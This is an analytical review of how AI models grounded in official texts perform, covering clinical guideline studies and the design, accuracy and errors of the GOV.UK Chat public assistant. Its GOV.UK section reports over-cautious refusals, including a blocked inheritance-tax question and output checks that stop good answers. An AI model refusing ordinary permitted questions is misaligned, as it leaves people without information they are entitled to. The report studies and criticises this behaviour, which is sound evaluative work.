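The model with the marginally higher fidelity score gave three times as many unsafe answers, mostly because it left out important details. The paper's headline 67% reduction in unsafe responses is the difference between these two models. It doesn't measure the effect of grounding, since both models were grounded and the clinicians rated no ungrounded answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that models without a separate reasoning stage, such as GPT-4.1, keep to the supplied text better, but a difference of two answers in 70 between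 one model of each kind is too little evidence for that.

They also tested a simpler method, which was to let the model search only NICE's website. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.9% for fidelity from memory, 88.3% with this restricted search and 99.1% with ten passages from the team's own index. The restricted search gave about three-quarters of the improvement without requiring an index to be built. The judge may also have marked down some accurate statements that came from other NICE pages.

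### How much retrieval loses

A researcher can measure how much searching worsens a model's results by comparing them with its results when given the right text directly. Vollmer and colleagues did this for one model in their test on the 156-page German guideline for oral cavity cancer.

The table gives the results for all five models in the main experiment, which compared each model's answers to 50 questions with and without five passages from the guideline. A language model judge scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and supplied the hallucination rates. The last column, which the software calculated from the retrieval logs, shows how often the models gave citations grounded in the retrieved text.

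| Model | Accuracy, without → with | Answers with hallucinations, without → with | Citations grounded in the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% | 52% |

Across the five models, accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80). The average answer also fell from 484 words to 264, so the judge's higher scores were not simply due to length. Another 20 questions on a second German guideline, about a drug-related disease of the jaw, gave a similar result. The results for citations were less impressive, since only GPT-5 came close to consistently providing traceable recommendations.

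The hallucination figures depend considerably on who assessed the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, whereas the judge later flagged 36%. The surgeons also flagged 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 with the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's figures as replacing the earlier ones, and the surgeons' rates in a second round were close to the judge's. But the exact size of the benefit is hard to trust when one measure shows a tenfold improvement and another shows none.

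The team also tested DeepSeek with the correct section of the guideline placed directly in the prompt. DeepSeek scored 4.08 for accuracy when answering from memory, 4.44 with retrieved passages and 4.96 with the correct section. Retrieval therefore achieved about 41% of the improvement that came from supplying the correct section (0.36 of 0.88 points).

Failed searches can't explain all of the missing 0.52 points. The search found the right section for 92% of the questions, which would mean four misses in 50. Over 50 questions, the gap adds up to 26 points, and the four misses could explain at most 16 of them, since an answer can't drop by more than four points on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek must have lost at least 10 points on questions where the search succeeded. The retrieved passages were only about 400 tokens long, so some may have held just part of the section. The other four passages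 may also have distracted the model.

Answers seem to be least accurate when a question draws on several sections of the guideline. In the first round, surgeons rated the accuracy of the GPT-5 version with the guideline at 4.46 on easy questions, 3.74 on medium ones and 3.54 on hard ones. The team had assigned difficulty partly by how many sections a complete answer required. The four models without the guideline scored about the same on easy questions (2.42 to 2.81) as on hard ones (2.54 to 2.98), which suggests that the hard questions weren't simply harder medicine. However, there were only nine easy questions, and this round wasn't effectively blinded.

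The surgeons also rated how much of the reference answer each response covered. GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.56 to 3.72 for the four models without any added source, though part of that gap may come from GPT-5 itself. ConsensusGPT, a GPT-5 assistant that searches scientific literature, scored 4.22, so its answers were about as complete as those of GPT-5 with the guideline, even though the reference answers came from that guideline.

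### Showing the guideline's own lines

One way to keep models from leaving out conditions when they summarise is to have them select passages from the guideline instead. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot they built for University College London Hospitals that shows doctors the text of local guidelines word for word. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first chooses the guideline that matches the question. It then reads the guideline with its lines numbered and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, which the software displays. Because the model doesn't write any of the text the doctor sees, it can't invent or alter a dose.

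In an automatic test on six short guidelines, the chatbot found every line the answer key required (recall 1.00), but more than half of the lines it displayed were unnecessary (precision 0.43). For questions about a hot, swollen joint, precision was only 0.10.

The perfect recall came from combining five runs of the model per question. If one run misses a needed line 10% of the time, five independent runs would all miss it once in 100,000 questions. But runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller. Each run can also add unnecessary lines.

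When seven doctors tried the chatbot in the hospital, it ran only once per question because the connection was poor. They reported one major omission in 39 ratings of its answers to prepared questions, and one major and one minor omission in 16 ratings of its answers to their own questions. They called 85% of the answers to prepared questions very relevant, compared with 44% for their own. The chatbot took 34 seconds to answer three questions that took the doctors 90 seconds to look up.

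The same group then tested the idea on more questions and with larger models in *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians rated two methods' answers to 96 questions about the hospital's guidelines. In one method, the model selected line numbers, as before. In the other, it copied out the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and labeled any that were critical to safety.

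| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |

The line-number method made no major omissions in 96 answers, so its true rate is probably below about 3%. But the two methods also differed in how much text they asked for. The line-number prompt asked for as many relevant lines as possible and told the model to include a line when in doubt, while the other prompt asked for the minimum. The line-number answers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the others. Much of the difference in omissions may therefore come from asking for more text. A prompt that asks for brevity seems risky even when it also asks the model to keep whatever matters for safety.

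Quoted text can also fail to answer the question. The clinicians judged four of the 96 line-number answers irrelevant. The system must choose only one guideline per question, so it can't combine advice for a patient whose two conditions fall under separate guidelines. It also doesn't handle flowcharts or tables, so one answer about kidney stones lacked a discharge criterion.

Selecting line numbers worked less well on long documents. The hospital's guidelines averaged 746 words, while the NICE guidelines in the same study averaged 5,224. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini selected an average of 441 words, although the reference answers averaged 28. The model usually recovered more of the required medical terms when it first drafted an answer from memory and a second step then picked out guideline sentences that supported, expanded or corrected the draft. The draft seems to help the model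 recognise what to look for, much as reasoning about a case first helped Kim and colleagues' system to search. When software first cut each guideline to the sections likely to be relevant, about 800 words in total, selecting line numbers again gave the highest recall.

### Choosing between the three methods

**Supplying the whole document** makes sense when an assistant covers one guideline, the guideline fits comfortably in the prompt and the model is strong enough to use it. An average NICE guideline is about 13,000 tokens long, while ten passages from the NICE index total 2,000 to 6,000, so supplying the whole guideline means processing two to six times as much text per question. That is a modest increase if it prevents omissions. Each German rheumatology chatbot had only one guideline to search and still abstained on 45 questions that the guideline answered. With the full text in the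 prompt, a capable model might have answered many of them. A developer using a small model should test both methods, because supplying the long document may make its answers worse than searching would.

A collection the size of NICE's requires retrieval, but the search can identify the right guideline and then supply all of it, or at least the full chapter, which keeps conditions and exceptions together. This works only if the question reveals which guideline applies. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that when the patient's symptoms could fit many diseases, a strong model choosing up to five reference entries by title included the right one only 56% of the time. In that situation, searching passages from many guidelines is probably safer than committing to one. The number of passages to retrieve should come from tests on questions that need several recommendations, since a test with one right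 passage per question will make a short list look sufficient.

**Quotation** suits doses, thresholds and lists of criteria, where a small change in wording can cause harm. It also suits readers who can skip a few irrelevant lines, such as a hospital doctor using a short protocol. It does not suit a patient reading a guideline written for specialists, and someone who asks how two recommendations apply to their own case needs more than the two texts. An assistant could write a short explanation and show each recommendation in full beneath it. The reader could then see any condition the explanation left out, provided the search had found the recommendation.

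## GOV.UK Chat: a public assistant limited to government guidance

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's app. It answers the public's questions using only guidance from GOV.UK, the government's website. In October 2025 its index held about 700,000 passages on subjects from passports to pensions, nearly 70 times as many as the NICE system's index. The passages all come from one publisher, so this is single-source grounding, but many departments write them.

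### From the first trial to the app

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, built a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and tested a version that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes three internal rounds of testing, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot with 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful.

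Experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GDS wanted for an official site. A few answers contained invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The software handled each page as a single passage, and some pages were too long for the model. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which makes each error more likely to do harm.

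Two public pilots followed before the launch:

| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, 2025 (four weeks) | 641 | 2,670 |
| First weeks in the app, from 26 March 2026 | more than 7,800 | more than 15,000 |

The website pilot was aimed at small businesses. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that it ran on GPT-4o and that 30 business pages linked to it. GDS later switched to Anthropic's Claude models.

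The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to Trendall (2026) in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, and only about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that chatbot users asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

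In August 2026, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still described the chatbot as experimental. The next planned improvement was to help people ask their first question, especially those with little experience of AI. The US government launched its own chatbot a month later, with more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

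### From question to answer

GDS has published unusually full descriptions of how the system works. The two main ones are *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) and an official transparency record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*. Together they give roughly these steps:

1. Software looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers in the question. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why.
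2. A language model checks whether the user is trying to trick the system into an inappropriate answer.
3. A model classifies the question and picks a response. It can reply to a greeting, ask the user to clarify, decline a request for advice or pass the question on to the search.
4. The software searches the index for passages by meaning. It then adjusts the ranking with weights for different types of document, so that current guidance comes out ahead of less relevant pages.
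5. Claude receives the passages, along with each page's description and the headings above each passage. Its instructions are to answer only from this material, ignore its training and cite the pages it uses. If the passages answer only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance.
6. Another model call checks the finished answer for problems such as advice, personal data or political rhetoric. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

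The answer comes with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. It takes 10.7 seconds on average to arrive. GDS would like to show the first words while the model is still writing, as most chatbots do, but it would have to redesign the final check, which requires a finished answer.

That check can also block good answers. When the team added it, *Output guardrails* (2024) warned that these false alarms would make the chatbot less useful and called for measuring them in live use.

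A reporter for Which?, the British consumer organisation, seems to have met both kinds of refusal when asking how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The first two attempts got a short message that the chatbot could not give advice or could not answer. The third got a message that the response did not meet the content guidelines, which suggests that the model had written an answer and the final check had blocked it. Asking how to reduce the value of an estate "for inheritance tax purposes" didn't work either.

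The chatbot declined because the question sounded like a request for advice. A gap in coverage probably wasn't the cause, since GOV.UK has plenty of guidance on inheritance tax. The chatbot might have answered a question about which gifts are exempt, but someone who knew to ask that would need it less.

### What counts as accurate

GDS judges the system by six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search found.
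- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system deals correctly with questions outside its scope.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

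Groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness all measure the answer's fidelity to GOV.UK. The completeness criterion improves on the NICE system's fidelity score, which did not account for omissions. But none of the six criteria would reveal an error in GOV.UK's guidance.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, counting one as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK applies to its published pages. Many of the answers that fail cover only part of the question.

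Partial answers are common partly because people ask questions that cut across departments. GDS's favourite example is a new parent who asks what help is available. The full answer combines guidance from the tax authority (HMRC), the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education. As with the concussion questions, the answer is incomplete if the assistant misses any one of these pieces of guidance.

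The other reason is that GDS chose to have the system give partial answers when it could have abstained. Abstaining would raise the accuracy score and lower the answer rate, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other. A partial answer with a link usually helps someone who wants to know where to start, but it is worse than no answer if the missing part would reverse the conclusion.

The 14-point rise is hard to attribute to any one change, because GDS replaced the model and rewrote the prompt and the search over the same period. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If the 90% figure comes from those, its margin of error is about 2 points, so the sample was probably large enough. A breakdown by topic would be more useful than a larger sample, because a mistake about tax does more harm than a mistake about where to find a form.

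GDS reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope, which implies that it fails to answer 12%. This is after the team added clarifying questions, because some people in the website pilot had phrased answerable questions in ways the system couldn't handle. The 12% includes both failed searches and over-cautious refusals, which GDS doesn't report separately.

If the 90% applies only to questions that got an answer, about 79% of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The government says some of its call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could deal with up to half. If the chatbot received 50,000 in-scope questions a day, 39,600 would get a fully accurate answer, 4,400 would get an answer that was not fully accurate, and 6,000 would get no answer.

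It is unclear how many questions fall outside the chatbot's scope. GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of the 2,670 that people asked in the app pilot. If GDS reviewed every in-scope question, the other half were questions the chatbot isn't meant to answer. But GDS doesn't say whether it reviewed all of them or a sample. Some users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their records, which published guidance can't replace.

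The survey results are much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 survey responses. Those percentages match 33 and 29 people, and the 95% interval for the first is about 59% to 84%. They are also close to the 2023 results, when nearly 70% found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. I suspect that the new survey was too small to detect an improvement and that users don't notice most of the errors GDS has since removed.

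### Is it better than the alternatives?

GDS says the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions and checked their answers against GOV.UK. It found the models usually accurate but unreliable, with some answers badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Telling the models to be more concise made them less accurate.

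The institute didn't test GOV.UK Chat, but its test questions are public, so GDS could run them through the chatbot and publish the result. The comparison would favour the chatbot because, as in the neurology study, the answer key comes from the permitted source. That is less of a problem here, since most people who ask how to claim a benefit want to know the government's own rules.

In GDS's tests, the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the site but only comparable to GOV.UK Search, the site's older search box. Ian Murray, then the responsible minister, told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to *AI is exposing the organisation* (Public Sector Network). But GDS's account of the pilots contains no accuracy figure for helpline staff. Staff can also ask follow-up questions and look up a caller's record, so a fair comparison would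 have to count how many callers ended up with the right outcome.

### What the tax specialists found

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of people who can't afford a tax adviser, tried the chatbot on a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | LITRG's assessment |
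|---|---|---|
| Do I have to file a tax return if my bank paid me £5,000 in interest? | This is below the £10,000 threshold for registering, but other factors may apply | Right, comprehensive and useful |
| Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value |
| My pension is £33,000. Do I have to give back my heating payment? | No, but check whether your income is over the threshold | Partly right, because the £35,000 threshold applies to all taxable income |

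The answer about the house is the most serious, because someone who relied on it could give away a property and then owe a large tax bill. LITRG doesn't report which pages the answer linked to, so an outsider can't tell whether the search missed the rule on gifts or the model misapplied it.

The heating answer failed in a more common way. A pensioner with £33,000 from a pension and £3,000 from savings would have to repay the money, but the answer began with "No". The warning came later, and LITRG worries that people will stop reading before they reach it.

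Other testers found the same weakness near other thresholds. *The Times* asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot said they would stay eligible, but did not mention that eligibility ends when adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. Which? asked whether a person starts paying tax on earning £12,570 a year. The chatbot correctly said no, but tax begins just above that amount.

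In all three cases, the answer may have been right for the figures in the question while leaving the user unaware of how close the limit was. Clarifying questions would help with the pension and the childcare, but GDS designed them for ambiguous questions, and these two seem clear to anyone who doesn't know the rule. It would be simpler for the chatbot to state the threshold and what counts towards it before answering yes or no, much as it did for the bank interest.

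Which? also got a mixed answer on rental income. The chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the 5 October registration deadline, but left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, that they can't simply deduct mortgage interest, and that new digital reporting rules had applied to some of them since April. When the reporter asked about the reporting rules directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with the right dates, so it could evidently find that information even though it had left it out of the earlier answer.

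LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below the official 90%. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, and it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Its finding and GDS's could both be right if tax questions are harder than average.

Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owe the tax and may also have to pay a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. But the app repeatedly tells people to check the linked guidance, so Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get anyone out of a penalty. The warnings are sensible, but they leave the risk with users, who are the least able to spot a mistake.

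### Questions the guidance doesn't answer

GOV.UK's general guidance covers common situations. For unusual ones, tax advisers use HMRC's manuals, the much more detailed guidance that HMRC writes for its own staff. In *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that the chatbot doesn't use these manuals and concludes that it may not suit complex questions. The tax publisher Ross Martin, in *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, considers it unlikely to be useful beyond basic questions.

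This gap is partly a choice, because the government has already written the manuals. Including them would let the chatbot answer more questions, such as those about a house that only one of its two owners lives in. But the chatbot might then answer an ordinary question using a technical passage for tax inspectors instead of plain guidance for the public, and the reader might not understand it. A developer could reduce that risk by searching the manuals only when the general guidance has no answer, as in the fallback design described earlier.

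When guidance is thin, GDS's stated policy is to give a partial answer that acknowledges the limitation, or no answer. This is reasonable if the system recognises that the guidance is thin, but a search engine can't distinguish a short page that states a general rule without its exceptions from a complete one.

The restriction also excludes material from people who think the guidance is wrong or misleading. In tax, the law takes precedence over HMRC's summary of it, and advisers and charities sometimes argue that the summary is incomplete. LITRG publishes its own tax guides, but the chatbot can't retrieve them. A user who asks whether HMRC's interpretation of a rule is open to challenge can get only what the government has published. An answer that repeated a mistaken page would also get full marks on the six criteria.

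### How the index keeps up with the website

Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist at GDS, said in 2024 that it chose retrieval over training a model on GOV.UK's text mainly because the site changes every day. A government case study, also titled *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service), adds that frequent updates make retrieval more accurate than fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new text. A fine-tuned model would need more training after every batch of edits, and it might still produce an old figure it had learned. With retrieval, the software only has to replace the old passage.

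The team first decided to get updates from the message queue that already supplied GOV.UK's search and email alerts, because it delivers changes almost instantly. Another option was a copy of the site's content in a database for analysts, but that copy could be several days old (*Pilot Technical Architecture*, 2024).

*Message Queue consumption*, part of GDS's documentation for developers, explains what happens when a department publishes or edits a page. The publishing system sends a message containing the page's content. The chatbot's software locks the page's address so that two updates can't interfere, and ignores the message if the index already has a newer version. If the department has withdrawn the page, the software deletes its passages from the index. Otherwise it splits the page into passages at its headings, compares them with those already in the index and creates new vectors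 only for the ones that have changed.

Splitting at headings also lets an answer link to the relevant part of a page. This is partly why the team decided in 2025 not to use the Google system behind the website's search, which could divide pages only by size. But the team has to write code for each type of document, and it had not yet covered them all, according to *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025). The software also skips pages that aren't in English. Either gap can leave a question unanswered even when the answer is on GOV.UK.

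An old passage can stay in the index if an update fails. The software puts the message back in the queue and tries again if the error is a known type, but otherwise it discards the message and a developer has to fix the code. Until then, the index presumably keeps the old version of the page. The link in the answer would still lead to the current version, so a user who followed it could notice the difference.

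Updating the index leaves old conversations unchanged. The app keeps a user's chat history for 90 days, and the chatbot uses earlier messages to interpret new questions. If a threshold changes in April, someone who asked about it in March and returns to the chat may still have the old figure on the screen and in the model's prompt. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises people to clear their chats when they change the subject, because this makes answers more accurate. Clearing them at the start of a tax year would also make sense.

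### One publisher with many authors

GOV.UK offers less assurance of consistency than a single medical guideline, which a doctor can assume one committee tried to make consistent. The site has over 700,000 pages, of which GDS counts about 80,000 as guidance, and different departments edit them at different times. GDS acknowledges in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the chatbot can only be as good as the pages that departments publish.

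Suppose a threshold appears on ten pages, and each time it changes, editors have a 98% chance of correcting each page. If those chances are independent, at least one page will be out of date after about 18% of changes. The index will copy any outdated pages along with the rest. A person browsing the site would probably read only one page and never learn of the conflict. The chatbot may retrieve both versions, so it could detect the conflict, but it could also choose the wrong figure.

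GDS handles this mainly through the ranking weights, which favour more current and relevant pages. The weights help when one page is a current guide and the other an old announcement, but much less when both are current guides from different departments. GDS's descriptions of the system don't mention a step that compares the retrieved passages and tells the user if they conflict.

Having many authors also makes errors harder to correct. GDS rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because with so many topics every change has to work across the whole site. If the chatbot misstates the rule on giving a house to a sister, GDS won't add an instruction about sisters. Someone has to find out whether the page, the search or the model caused the error. If the page is wrong, HMRC can correct it, which also helps people who read the website. Departments can try questions in a web version of the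 chatbot, according to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, so they can see whether a rewritten page produces a better answer.

They could also use the index to find inconsistencies before users do. The software already stores every passage by meaning, so it could pick out pairs that discuss the same allowance and flag any that give different amounts. Many of the flagged pairs would concern different tax years or different groups of people, so an editor would have to check them. But each real conflict the editor resolved would improve both the website and the chatbot.

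## What happens when the supplied reference is current, outdated or from the wrong country

How much harm an outdated page does depends on how the model responds when the page contradicts what it learned in training. In a Google Research study from November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this by giving models the same patient cases with no reference text, with web results, with the right entry from a medical reference work, and with an entry that was out of date or written for another country.

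### From one reference work to 4,561 cases

The reference work was BMJ Best Practice, which doctors consult while treating patients. It has an entry, called a monograph, for each condition. The editors summarise guidelines and newer evidence, and add expert opinion where evidence is scarce. The US edition follows American guidelines, while the International edition also draws on British, European and other guidelines. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 436 monographs, 354 from the US edition and 82 from the International edition on topics where the two differ.

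Google's Gemini 3 Flash first turned each monograph into four structured records: a treatment decision tree and separate lists of tests, complications and other conditions that could explain the symptoms. The tree branches on facts such as disease severity or the failure of an earlier drug. Further model calls checked the records against the monograph. Gemini then wrote two to four patient cases for each list item or path through a tree, each with a reference answer. Another check rejected cases whose details didn't clearly lead to that answer. The US monographs yielded 32,621 cases, from which the team sampled a core set of 3,200, with 800 for each type of record.

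For two further sets of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared two editions of the same monograph and kept only the differences that would change what a doctor does, such as which drug to prescribe or which threshold to apply. Comparing the US and International editions gave 731 pairs of cases, each pair with one patient in each country. Comparing the US editions of December 2025 and September 2026 gave 630 cases on advice that had changed.

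The comparison over time also measures how quickly this reference changes. Editors revised 283 US topics in those nine months, and 140 of the revisions (49%) changed the clinical advice. If all 283 are among the 354 US monographs, the advice changed in 40% of the collection. At a constant rate, an operator who never updated its copy would have outdated advice on about half the topics after a year. The count of 140 is approximate, because a model identified the changes and no clinician checked the full list. The rate might also be quite different in another nine months, because one new guideline can change several monographs at once.

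### How Gemini graded Gemini

Each model wrote a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash then compared the plan with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 4:

- 4: it matches the recommendation or is an equally appropriate alternative.
- 3: it is not ideal, but safe.
- 2: it has a clinically significant omission or a poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm.
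- 1: it includes a contraindicated treatment or an unsafe dose, or misses an emergency.

Guideline adherence is the share of answers that scored 4. On the changed and regional cases, the grader also received the specific difference between the editions and checked whether the plan followed the right edition.

The grader agreed exactly with doctors on 89% of 200 plans. But the doctors gave 158 of those plans the top score of 4, so a grader that always gave a 4 would have agreed 79% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.67. Even that may be too high, because the doctors saw ratings from an earlier version of the grader before giving their own, and the team tuned the grader on the same 200 plans. Nobody has yet compared the grader with doctors on the changed or regional cases.

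Adherence scores also favor complete plans. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for the same 200 cases and scored only 50.5%, although 2% of their plans were major deviations. They lost marks mostly for leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks, and more than half of the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. A busy doctor writes down the next few steps, while a model can list every textbook test without losing marks.

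After reading a plan by Gemini 3 Flash, the doctors revised their own and scored 70.0%. A second look without AI might also have helped, but the study had no control group to test this. The doctors seemed willing to overrule the model, and one rejected its advice to start thyroid hormone before the blood results were back. But advice from an outdated edition may look reasonable, and the study did not test whether doctors would notice it.

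BMJ Best Practice supplied both the permitted text and the answer key, which favours the grounded models as it did in the neurology test. Google's parent company funded the study, which tested only Google models and used them to write and grade the cases. BMJ, a partner in the study, also has its own interest in a good result. BMJ Group's article *BMJ Best Practice*, about the reference's role in AI, describes an earlier Google system, AMIE, that retrieved this content and was scored partly on agreement with it. The new cases can't be released because BMJ licenses the text, so outsiders would have to rebuild the test from the published prompts.

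These problems matter more for the absolute scores than for comparisons between current and superseded text, because every condition had the same model, patients and grader, and both editions came from the same publisher.

### Memory, web search and the right monograph

The models were tested on the core set under eight conditions. The last column shows the average of all seven models' published scores for each condition.

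| What the model used | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (weakest) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (strongest) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 71.6% | 83.1% | 77.4% |
| Web search | 71.9% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Four drafts combined | 74.4% | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| Web search and four drafts | 74.5% | 84.6% | 80.2% |
| Up to five monographs it chose | 73.2% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Excerpts it chose from up to five monographs | 78.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
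| The correct monograph | 77.5% | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| The correct excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% | 92.5% |

Web search added only 0.8 points on average, but the search was limited. The model wrote all its queries in one batch, before seeing any results, and received the top two results for each. It couldn't rephrase a query that had returned nothing useful or open another page to check an unclear point, as newer assistants can. The core cases also came from US monographs, and the models' training had probably already covered American medicine well. Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.2 points from searching, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only 0.3.

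Writing four drafts and merging them helped more than searching the web, probably because one draft often contains a step that another leaves out. But neither method helped nearly as much as supplying the right text. The weakest model with the correct excerpt did better than the strongest model with web search and four drafts.

The correct excerpt added 18.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 13.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model gained less because it made fewer errors without the excerpt. It used the text at least as well, since the excerpt eliminated 77% of its non-adherent answers, compared with 72% of the older model's.

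### Why the excerpt beat the whole monograph

The correct excerpt was whichever of the four structured records matched the type of case. Treatment questions came with the treatment tree, and test questions came with the list of tests. Gemini had written the cases from those same records, so part of the excerpt's advantage came from how the cases were made. An editor's summary of the monograph would not fit the questions as closely, so 96.2% is best read as an upper limit.

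The rest of the excerpt's advantage seems real. A monograph covers every patient group, disease stage and line of treatment, so a model can apply a rule meant for a different patient. In one case, a patient with back pain had a weak foot and a reduced ankle reflex, which call for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs with the excerpt, but with the full monograph it usually postponed or declined the scan, following the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

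Bergamaschi and colleagues had a model sort the remaining errors of Gemini 3.8 Flash into four groups:

| Main error, as a share of all answers | Correct excerpt | Correct monograph |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a main treatment or test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Postponed something that was needed at once | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| Applied the wrong criteria or threshold | 0.82% | 1.99% |
| Left out a secondary check | 0.96% | 2.55% |
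| All errors | 3.83% | 7.61% |

Almost three-quarters of the additional errors with the monograph are in the third and fourth rows. Clinicians didn't review how the errors were sorted, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model finds the main recommendation in a long text and misses the details around it.

An excerpt does worse than the full monograph when the answer is spread over several sections. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model given only the excerpt on tests ordered every necessary scan but omitted the antibiotics, which appear only under treatment. It included them when given the full monograph.

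This helps explain why the result differs from that of the concussion study, where supplying the whole guideline worked far better than supplying the few recommendations that a basic search returned. A researcher chose the right section for Google's excerpt. A short text is better than a long one only if it still contains everything relevant, and a deployed assistant has to find that text by itself.

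The conditions in which the model chose for itself are therefore closer to real use. In those conditions, excerpts still scored 3.5 points higher on average than full monographs. They also did almost as well as the correct full monograph, so cutting irrelevant text helped about as much as always finding the right entry.

### Choosing a monograph before knowing the diagnosis

The model read the patient's case and a list of 354 titles, then chose up to five. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash included the monograph the case was based on.

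| Type of case | Correct monograph among those chosen |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 97.3% |
| Tests | 88.8% |
| Complications | 88.0% |
| Diagnosis | 56.1% |

In a treatment case, the patient usually has a known disease, and its name is the title of the relevant text. In a diagnosis case, the symptoms could fit many titles, so the model has to guess the diagnosis before it can find the text that would help with it. Gemini also wrote some of the diagnosis cases to resemble a different disease at first.

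The failures did less damage than one would expect from the 56.1% figure, because diagnosis was one of the models' strongest areas without any text, and the best models scored close to 90% or higher on it. They were weaker on tests and treatment, where choosing a title was much easier.

Irrelevant monographs may also have made answers worse. Across the four types, the correct monograph was among those chosen about 82.6% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have scored 90.8% if the correct monograph had brought its full average benefit whenever it was chosen and the others had had no effect, but it scored 88.9%. When the model could choose up to nine monographs instead of three, it found the correct one more often, but the answers hardly improved.

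The study didn't test searching the monographs' text. This might work better for undiagnosed symptoms than choosing a monograph by its title, because a description of symptoms can match a passage even if it doesn't suggest a disease.

### Advice that had changed

On the changed and regional cases, the models received full monographs, not excerpts. These are averages over the seven models, some of them worked out from the differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report:

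| What the model used | Changed US advice | Regional cases, US patient | Regional cases, patient abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| The right edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| The wrong edition | Well below memory | Well below memory | Well below memory |

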